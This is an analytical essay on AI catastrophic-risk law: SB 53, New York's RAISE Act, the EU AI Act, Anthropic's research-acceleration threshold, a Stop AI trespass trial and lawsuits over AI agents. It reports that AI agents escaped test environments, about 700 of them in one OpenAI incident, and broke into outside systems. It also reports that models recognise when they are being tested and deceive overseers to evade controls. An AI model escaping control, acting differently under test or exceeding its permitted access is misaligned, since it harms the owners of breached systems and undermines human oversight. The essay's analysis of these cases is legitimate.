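California, New York and the European Union have passed laws meant to prevent catastrophes caused by AI, but none of the laws states how likely such a catastrophe is. Legislators avoided choosing between forecasts of 3% and 0.38% by basing the laws on things they could measure, such as computing power and revenue. The laws apply to developers of the largest models, who must look for dangerous abilities, disclose what they find and follow safety plans that they mostly write themselves.

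### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on an advanced model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

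- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Extinction would be a far larger event. The definition is closer to the smaller disaster that the expert panel gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050, though the panel set its damage figure at $100 billion. The definition excludes slow harms such as unemployment, and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere.

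The statute does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated it. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Neither test sets a percentage. A month-long failure of the power grid would certainly cost more than $1 billion, but the hypothetical panel's 5% estimate covered every developer in the world. If five developers contributed equally to that risk, each would account for about 1%, and the statute does not settle whether 1% is material.

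In practice, a developer's main duties do not depend on the answer. They apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest apply only if the developer's revenue also exceeds $500 million a year. Nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. The legislators made the forecast themselves when they wrote in their findings that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have catastrophic capabilities.

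A legislature can rely on a finding that weak because American courts review ordinary economic laws very lightly, though it would not have saved OSHA's limit in the Benzene case. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court accepted that such laws may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A developer challenging an AI law would have a better chance with a free speech argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. An AI company could make the same objection to a law requiring it to publish its opinion of its own model's dangers.

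Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside testers. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

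The state does little checking of its own. The Office reviews incident reports, but no official has to approve a framework or a model. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that developers who find a risk do not have to reduce it. This is partly right. A developer must follow its published framework, including any safeguards it promises there, but it could set its thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them.

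The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful. If a company announced that the risk of its model evading control was negligible, the Attorney General could perhaps prove that the company's own tests had recorded dozens of escapes, though not that the true risk was 1%. The statute exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a court would judge whether the company was honest and had reasonable grounds for its claim, which courts routinely do.

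The rules on incident reports probably exclude some of the precursor events from which forecasters could learn most. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an escape generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped through a badly configured network and hurt nobody would probably not qualify.

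California has since added to the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September. The bills set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and, from 2029, bar unregistered auditors from conducting covered AI audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans later that month, amid alarm about rogue AI agents.

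### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But it was narrower than SB 53 in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk, but the harm itself need not be probable.

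Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban and adopted most of California's approach, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules, so it could later specify what evidence a risk assessment must contain. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

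Congress could override both laws but has not done so. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some of these laws as "impliedly preempted". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the agency can override state AI laws. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a judge. Colorado rewrote its AI law in May, before any judge could rule on the suits against it.

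A federal statute would be a greater threat to the state laws. In June, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, which could be hard if, for example, a state law had a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

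### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

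Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" these risks, so publishing an assessment is not enough. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models. If its evaluation produces a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards, and it can also restrict or recall a model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office when it suspects a "concrete identifiable risk". EU judges would probably interpret these phrases in line with Pfizer, which excluded purely hypothetical risks.

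The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 details how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and those who sign it can use it to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. For each danger, the developer defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers are acceptable.

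The chapter also requires signatories to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, though they may answer in words. A word like "moderate" would be as hard to check afterwards as the ratings Justice Rangiah gave the Australian states. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and explain their assumptions. Many of those timing estimates will prove right or wrong within a year or two, so the AI Office could build a record of each company's calibration.

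| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion of damage | As in California | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society |
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumption) |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Main checks | Attorney General can sue | Financial regulator and Attorney General | AI Office can test models |
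| December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines |

### Capability as a stand-in for harm

The AI laws regulate models according to what they can do, because nobody can predict how many catastrophes they might cause. A fire code can similarly limit how much petrol a shop stores without anyone predicting a fire there. But inspectors know how petrol burns and how much damage a given amount can do, whereas AI regulators have to assume that computing power indicates ability and that ability in a test indicates danger outside it.

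The first assumption weakens with time. Suppose that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's, though no less dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

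The second assumption is harder to fix. The 2026 edition of the *Safety Report* warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A good score on a dangerous task is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has the ability, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

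Anthropic's safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold that turns a test result into a duty. The policy covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer understand or control the process.

Anthropic first tried to test whether its models could do its researchers' work. By February 2026, the models scored so high on most of the relevant tests that the results were no longer very informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace entry-level researchers and that the risk from automated research was very low.

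In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged the evidence inadequate, criticising the survey's small sample, its wording and people's poor calibration on such questions. Even if all 16 employees had answered no, as many as 17% of similar staff might have answered yes (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace a researcher.

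The policy's second route to the threshold avoids that problem by measuring the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the route's three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

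In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

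No safety decision should depend on whether AI progress is estimated to have sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2, because such estimates are not that precise. After 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

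Even an exact doubling of the pace might not meet the threshold, because the policy compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI assistance would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI assistance. This rough calculation suggests that a company could truthfully report a doubling and still deny having met the threshold.

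Anthropic relied on a forecast when it stated, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its research progress, which it distinguished from what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had reported that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on the trend before any single model meets the threshold.

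Acting on an expectation is sensible. Benchmarks measure existing models, so a company that waited for them to confirm the acceleration would always act late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed a past acceleration of this kind only after it had happened. It had little obvious reason to exaggerate, since the finding brings extra safety work. But companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every danger they can think of.

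The forecast's weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, but it would let a company hide almost anything about its progress. Anthropic could have published a forecast that others could score later, such as an 80% chance that the factor will exceed two by June 2027, without revealing how it builds its models.

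Under the policy, Anthropic now plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from staff or from AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests of whether its models are pursuing the wrong goals. Meeting the threshold does not oblige the company to stop training more capable models. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic has declined to commit to them alone.

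California could enforce these plans only in part. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Attorney General can therefore penalise the company for breaking a promise in the policy only if the promise also appears in that framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers what the company publishes about the policy.

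Meeting the threshold does not show that a catastrophe is likely, that faster research leads to loss of control, or that the planned safeguards would fail. The evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, and fast progress on those may not carry over to research that requires judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone. METR's measurements give some support to the timeline but hardly any to the prediction of extinction.

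### How much evidence legislators should wait for

The *Safety Report* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should guide policy and that policy should produce evidence, for instance by making companies disclose more and by protecting outside researchers who test their models. Arvind Narayanan, who rejects probabilities of AI extinction as a guide to policy, co-wrote the paper. Sceptics can support the proposal because people can want better information without accepting a forecast of catastrophe.

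In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a regulator who demands equally strong evidence for every risk will neglect unprecedented ones, because the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what evidence to release, some harms are easier to measure than others, and harms that have happened before leave more evidence than those that have not. They also noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

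They are right about the bias, and it is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. But the bias cannot show that a particular danger is real. The tobacco companies' files contained evidence that smoking was harmful. AI companies' files may contain both reassuring and alarming results, and nobody outside can tell in what proportion. Both papers recommend making companies disclose more as the first remedy. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more about what happens while everyone waits.

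Newsom had commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024. Its three leaders were also among Bommasani's co-authors, but the report accepts more kinds of evidence, including history, modelling and simulations. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. The comparison makes AI forecasts look stronger than they are, because they aren't based on a theory like nuclear physics.

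SB 53 follows the California report's motto, "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. METR could challenge Anthropic's figures only because the company chose to give it access. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53 if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. The state would learn much more if it had a technical office that routinely read the full versions. That office would need to guard its independence, because many of the people who understand the evidence work for the companies or soon will. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California report's leaders, has since joined Anthropic.

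The law also leaves open what should happen once there is evidence. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators a yearly report with anonymised totals of safety incidents, but nobody has said how many incidents, or of what kind, would justify stricter rules. Russell Alexander asked the swine flu planners much the same question in 1976 and got no answer. California's legislators could set a threshold before they see the first report. For example, they might require any developer with two confirmed cases in a year of a model deceiving its overseers to admit state inspectors.

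## The OpenAI blockade trial and the suit to halt frontier AI

Current AI laws let developers keep building more capable models. In San Francisco, people who fear those models have tried to stop their development, first by blocking OpenAI's doors and later by filing a lawsuit against five companies.

Stop AI is a small California group that demands a permanent worldwide ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the protesters they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused. Prosecutors charged one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, with four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly.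 She did not deny taking part. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm.

### California's necessity defence

In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the judges listed six things that a defendant must support with evidence:

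1. The defendant broke the law to prevent a significant evil.
2. There was no adequate alternative.
3. The crime did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant sincerely believed the crime was necessary.
5. That belief was objectively reasonable.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

If substantial evidence is missing for even one of these, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider necessity. If the judge allows it, the defendant must still persuade the jury that the defence more likely than not applies.

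Human extinction would be a significant evil, and nobody seems to doubt that Kaufmyn was sincere. It was harder for her to show that the danger was imminent and that she had no adequate alternative. Imminence is not a listed element of the necessity defence, but California courts also require an emergency. Wayne Hsiung, an animal rights activist, had organised protests at two poultry farms where activists removed birds they thought were suffering. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that the months of preparation counted against him. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained volunteers, so the judges did not believe that an emergency had left Hsiung no choice. The trial judge had also seen "some inherent conflict" between an immediate danger and a planned event, according to the transcript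 in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025).

KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* notes that Stop AI had also planned its blockade, and chose a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it is hard to see what harm the chain could have prevented that day. Before the trial, Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". That is a very near-term forecast, but emergencies are usually more immediate. It is also more alarming than most experts' views. In 2026 the median member of the expert panel gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, a category that included events far short of extinction.

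The emergency rule suits a fire better than a danger that builds up slowly. If AI did escape human control for good, the last chance to prevent it might come long before anyone was hurt. Alexi's *What is the legal test for the necessity defense?* quotes a 1989 California ruling that leaves a little room for this. Under the ruling, the harm is in the "immediate future", but the defendant is expected to have had time to weigh the alternatives. A fairer test might be whether the crime was the last realistic chance to prevent the harm. Kaufmyn would probably fail that test too, because police cut the chain and nothing indicated that Saturday was a last chance.

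She also had fairly obvious lawful alternatives, since she could have protested on the sidewalk, lobbied legislators or supported a lawsuit. After her conviction, she told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies" (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She could reply that lobbying might be too slow, but a court would want to see that lobbying had failed before accepting a blockade as the only option.

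### How climate protesters have used the defence

Stop AI drew inspiration from climate groups such as Just Stop Oil, according to Techdirt. Climate protesters have had the most success with the necessity defence in Washington State, where it does not formally require the harm to be imminent.

In 2014 five activists blocked an oil train in Everett, Washington. The judge let jurors hear climate experts but then told them not to consider the necessity defense, because the activists had not shown that they lacked reasonable legal alternatives. The jury convicted them of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing the train. In 2019 a state appeals court reversed the burglary conviction of Ken Ward, who had shut a valve on an oil pipeline in 2016, because the trial judge had kept him from arguing necessity. In 2021 Washington's Supreme Court ruled for George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked coal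 and oil trains. It held that a legal alternative must be effective to count as reasonable, and that a history of failed attempts can be evidence that it is ineffective.

These rulings let Ward and Taylor argue necessity to a jury but did not acquit them. Both men could point to years of lawful campaigning and to harm that climate scientists had already measured. Stop AI was a much newer group, and the harm it feared had not begun. In any case, a California judge would not have to follow the Washington decisions.

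California courts also refuse the necessity defence when it would defeat a choice the law has already made. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), the California Court of Appeal held that demonstrators at an abortion clinic could not plead necessity. Abortion was then a constitutional right, whereas training an AI model is merely legal, so a prosecutor would have to extend the ruling somewhat to use it against Stop AI.

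### What the jury heard

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF reported that Judge Michael Begert dismissed one count, interference with a business, because of free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

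Stuart Russell testified as an expert for Kaufmyn, weeks after a federal judge had barred him from discussing extinction in Musk's case. It is unclear from public accounts whether Begert let the jury acquit her on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that jurors were not convinced that the danger justified breaking the law, which suggests that he did. But Russell's testimony alone does not show this, because it could have been admitted for a different reason.

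Hsiung lost on necessity, but a few weeks before Kaufmyn's verdict the appeals court held in his favor that an honest but mistaken belief that necessity makes a trespass legal can defeat a charge that requires a specific intent, such as trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn also faced. Hsiung had written opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor to support his belief. Russell could not tell jurors what the law was, but his evidence could have made Kaufmyn's fear, and so her belief that she was acting legally, look more genuine.

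California's attorney general complains that under this ruling "a belief in necessity is now a defense" (Roemer, 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*). The complaint has some merit, since the defence would favour people who are certain, however weak their evidence. Both sides have asked the state's Supreme Court to review the ruling.

Stop AI had hoped that ordinary jurors would judge the extinction threat, but jurors do not explain their verdicts. Even if they considered the necessity defense, they could have believed everything Russell told them and still thought that Kaufmyn should have moved to the sidewalk.

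### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking an injunction rather than money. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) states the aim in its title. A judge who granted the injunction would have to define "advanced" precisely enough for an engineer to know which training runs were forbidden.

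The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as the ban on unauthorised access to computers. It can be unfair even if no other law forbids it, and one common test weighs its harm against its usefulness. Break-ins to outside systems by AI agents fit better under "unlawful", while forecasts of catastrophe fit better under "unfair". But computer crime laws generally require the intruder to act knowingly, so the plaintiffs may have to show that a company is responsible for a break-in that none of its employees ordered.

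Besides OpenAI's July escape, Platkin LLP and the plaintiffs' other lawyers allege in the complaint that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall on Georgia's vote counts. They also say the companies were investigating thousands of similar events.

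These incidents are precursor events if the plaintiffs prove them, but they differ greatly in what they reveal. An agent that gets past a paywall may be finishing a task in a way its user never wanted. An agent that breaks out of a test environment has defeated a barrier meant to contain it. Neither has resisted a determined effort to shut it down. The total number of incidents also means little without the total number of runs. A thousand incidents would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents ran a million times, but one in ten million if they ran ten billion times. The companies have those figures, and the plaintiffs should ask for them first.

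### Why executives' forecasts are admissible

The plaintiffs also quote the people who run AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. If an expert witness merely repeated that number, it would be hearsay, the problem that kept extinction probabilities out of Musk's trial. But California's Evidence Code lets a plaintiff use a party's own statement against it. For a company, this covers statements by people it has authorised to speak on the subject, which would normally include a chief executive talking about the company's technology.

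The rule admits a party's own statements against it for reasons of fairness, not because they are reliable. A party does not need to cross-examine itself, and it remains free to explain or contradict what it said. Courts generally do not require the speaker to have first-hand knowledge, so they can admit an executive's guess even when they might exclude an expert's more careful estimate.

The rule works separately for each company. Amodei's 25% is an admission by Anthropic, but it is still hearsay if the plaintiffs use it to prove the danger against Google. Several of the other statements have problems of their own:

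| Statement | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Sam Altman, 2015 | Altman made it before OpenAI existed |
| AI development is like "summoning the demon" | Elon Musk, 2014 | Musk had no AI company then |
| About a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Dario Amodei, 2025 | No defined event, date or method |
| Advanced AI could "permanently destroy humanity" | Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | Gives a possibility, not a probability |
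| The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Anthropic securities filing, 2026 | Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every risk |

The judge would probably hear the case without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that there is no right to one in these cases. A judge sitting alone can more easily admit a frightening estimate and then give it little weight.

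### Do the insiders know best?

The case for trusting the executives is that they see unreleased models, failed safety tests and incident reports that outsiders do not. Many would also find it easier to raise money if the public thought their products were harmless. On this view, a 25% estimate from Amodei deserves more weight than the same estimate from a professor.

Critics call such remarks loose talk or promotion. Altman followed his line about the end of the world by promising "great companies" in the meantime, which sounds more like a joke than a risk assessment. People who worry about AI can be just as dismissive of company statements. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that the companies' risk ratings are "all marketing", used mostly to reassure the public. But campaigners who dismiss reassuring ratings as marketing need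 a reason to treat the same companies' alarming remarks as candid.

I think the best reason to give these remarks weight is inside knowledge, but only some of the speakers had it. Altman and Musk had no secret test results from their own AI companies in 2014 and 2015. Amodei did in 2025, but his 25% estimate depends both on what Anthropic's models do and on how governments and rival companies would respond to an AI that escaped, and he could learn only the first from test results.

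A less dramatic statement is much better evidence. After the July escape, OpenAI wrote that its models could, without sufficient safeguards, "find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". This statement was specific, recent and based on the company's own investigation. OpenAI also announced stricter safeguards. California generally bars plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove that a company was at fault earlier, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. The rule does not stop plaintiffs from using OpenAI's description of what its models can do.

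Lawyers can also ask an executive under oath how he arrived at his estimate. Asking Russell would not have been useful, because his estimates were second-hand. If Amodei cited internal tests, the plaintiffs could ask for them, and if he said that 25% was a feeling, the judge would know to give it little weight. Kaufmyn's lawyers tried to make Altman testify, but a judge cancelled the subpoena. The nonprofits have a stronger claim to executives' testimony because OpenAI is a party to their case.

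### Sargon and the plaintiffs' experts

The plaintiffs will probably need experts to explain how break-ins could lead to catastrophe. California's rule for admitting expert testimony comes from *Sargon*, the 2012 dental-implant case. The judge must exclude an opinion if it relies on material that experts cannot reasonably use, if that material does not support its reasoning, or if it is speculative. But the judge may not choose between two reasonable experts or exclude one for being unpersuasive.

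The expert in *Sargon* reasoned that the company would have matched the market leaders' profits because it was innovative, but he had no evidence that innovation had made any company like it a leader. An AI expert who inferred a 3% chance of extinction directly from agents escaping from tests would be making a similar leap. Repeating Amodei's figure would not help, because an admission can be admissible against Anthropic without being something an expert can reasonably rely on.

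As under the federal test, testimony about the escapes themselves would be easier to admit. It would support an order to isolate test systems or monitor agents better, but would give much less support to an order to stop all development.

### The injunction and the companies' likely answers

If the plaintiffs ask for an order before trial, the judge will weigh both how likely they are to win and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. A credible threat to human life would therefore count heavily, but even a forecast of extinction would not be enough unless the plaintiffs had some chance of winning under the statute. After a trial, they would have to prove a violation and show that it was likely to continue or happen again.

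Money is another obstacle. California normally requires anyone who wins an injunction before trial to guarantee payment of the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The judge sets the amount. Stopping five of the world's largest AI developers for months could cost them billions of dollars, and four nonprofits could not cover more than a small fraction of that.

The companies will probably begin by challenging the nonprofits' standing. Since voters changed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Fear of dying in a future catastrophe does not meet that requirement. But in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits could make the same argument if they had to divert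 staff from other work to respond to AI incidents, and not just to prepare the lawsuit. This argument is more promising than trying to meet the federal standing requirements, which the collider plaintiff failed to do.

On causation, each company can argue that it is not responsible for the others' agents, and all five can argue that foreign developers would continue if American ones stopped. Suing them together partly answers the second argument, because an order against all five would at least stop them from racing one another.

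The companies' best answer may be that the decision belongs to legislators. California judges can decline an unfair-competition claim that would require them to decide complicated economic policy, and an order halting frontier AI would very clearly do that. The companies will also cite SB 53, which regulates frontier models without banning them, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Under a 1999 decision of the state's Supreme Court, a statute protects a business practice only if it clearly permits the practice or bars the claim. SB 53 requires safety plans, which does not obviously permit a company to let its agents break into other people's computers.

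### California's suit over the July escape

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same law. The state's case is much easier because it concerns something that has already happened. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the July escape and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

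Bonta does not have to show that the state lost money or estimate the probability of extinction. Investigators can learn from logs what the agents did, which barriers failed and when OpenAI noticed. The penalties may be small, however. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each agent as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more.

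Forecasts still matter in Bonta's case because he calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". A warning from before July, such as an engineer's memo predicting that agents might escape through a particular weakness, would support that claim better than hindsight. Executives' public forecasts could also help show that OpenAI knew of the danger. The hearsay rule does not apply to a statement used only for that purpose, and a judge would not have to decide whether the forecasts were right. Altman's remarks from 2015 are too vague to prove much about what OpenAI knew, but a specific warning from 2026 could be very damaging.

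Neither suit could have progressed far by early December, since defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the papers. If Bonta wins a judgment against OpenAI, the nonprofits may be able to use the court's findings about the July escape against the company without proving them again. They could not use those findings in the same way against Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which are not parties to his case. If the case settles, the court might not make any findings.

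## How probable a harm must be before the law acts

California wants OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while the four nonprofits want five companies to stop developing advanced AI. Safer testing would be far less burdensome than a halt, so a much smaller chance of catastrophe could justify requiring it.

Suppose a catastrophe would do *L* dollars of damage and has a probability *p* of happening if nobody acts. A measure costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the expected loss, by making the catastrophe either less likely or less severe. The expected loss is *pL*, so the measure saves *epL* on average. It is worth its cost if *epL* is greater than *C*, which means

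*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It rises with the cost of the measure and falls if the measure is more effective or the catastrophe is worse.

### Carroll Towing and the cost of mistakes

American negligence law has had a version of this formula since *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In 1944 a barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier and hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore and nobody noticed the leak. The judge had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended. He reasoned that an owner is liable if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the injury, *L*. Because the harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, he held that the owner should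 have kept someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Dividing both sides of Hand's formula by *L* gives *P* > *B*/*L*, the action threshold for a precaution that removes the whole risk (*e* = 1). Hand put no numbers into his formula. He could rely on long experience of barges breaking loose, and he knew what the accident had cost.

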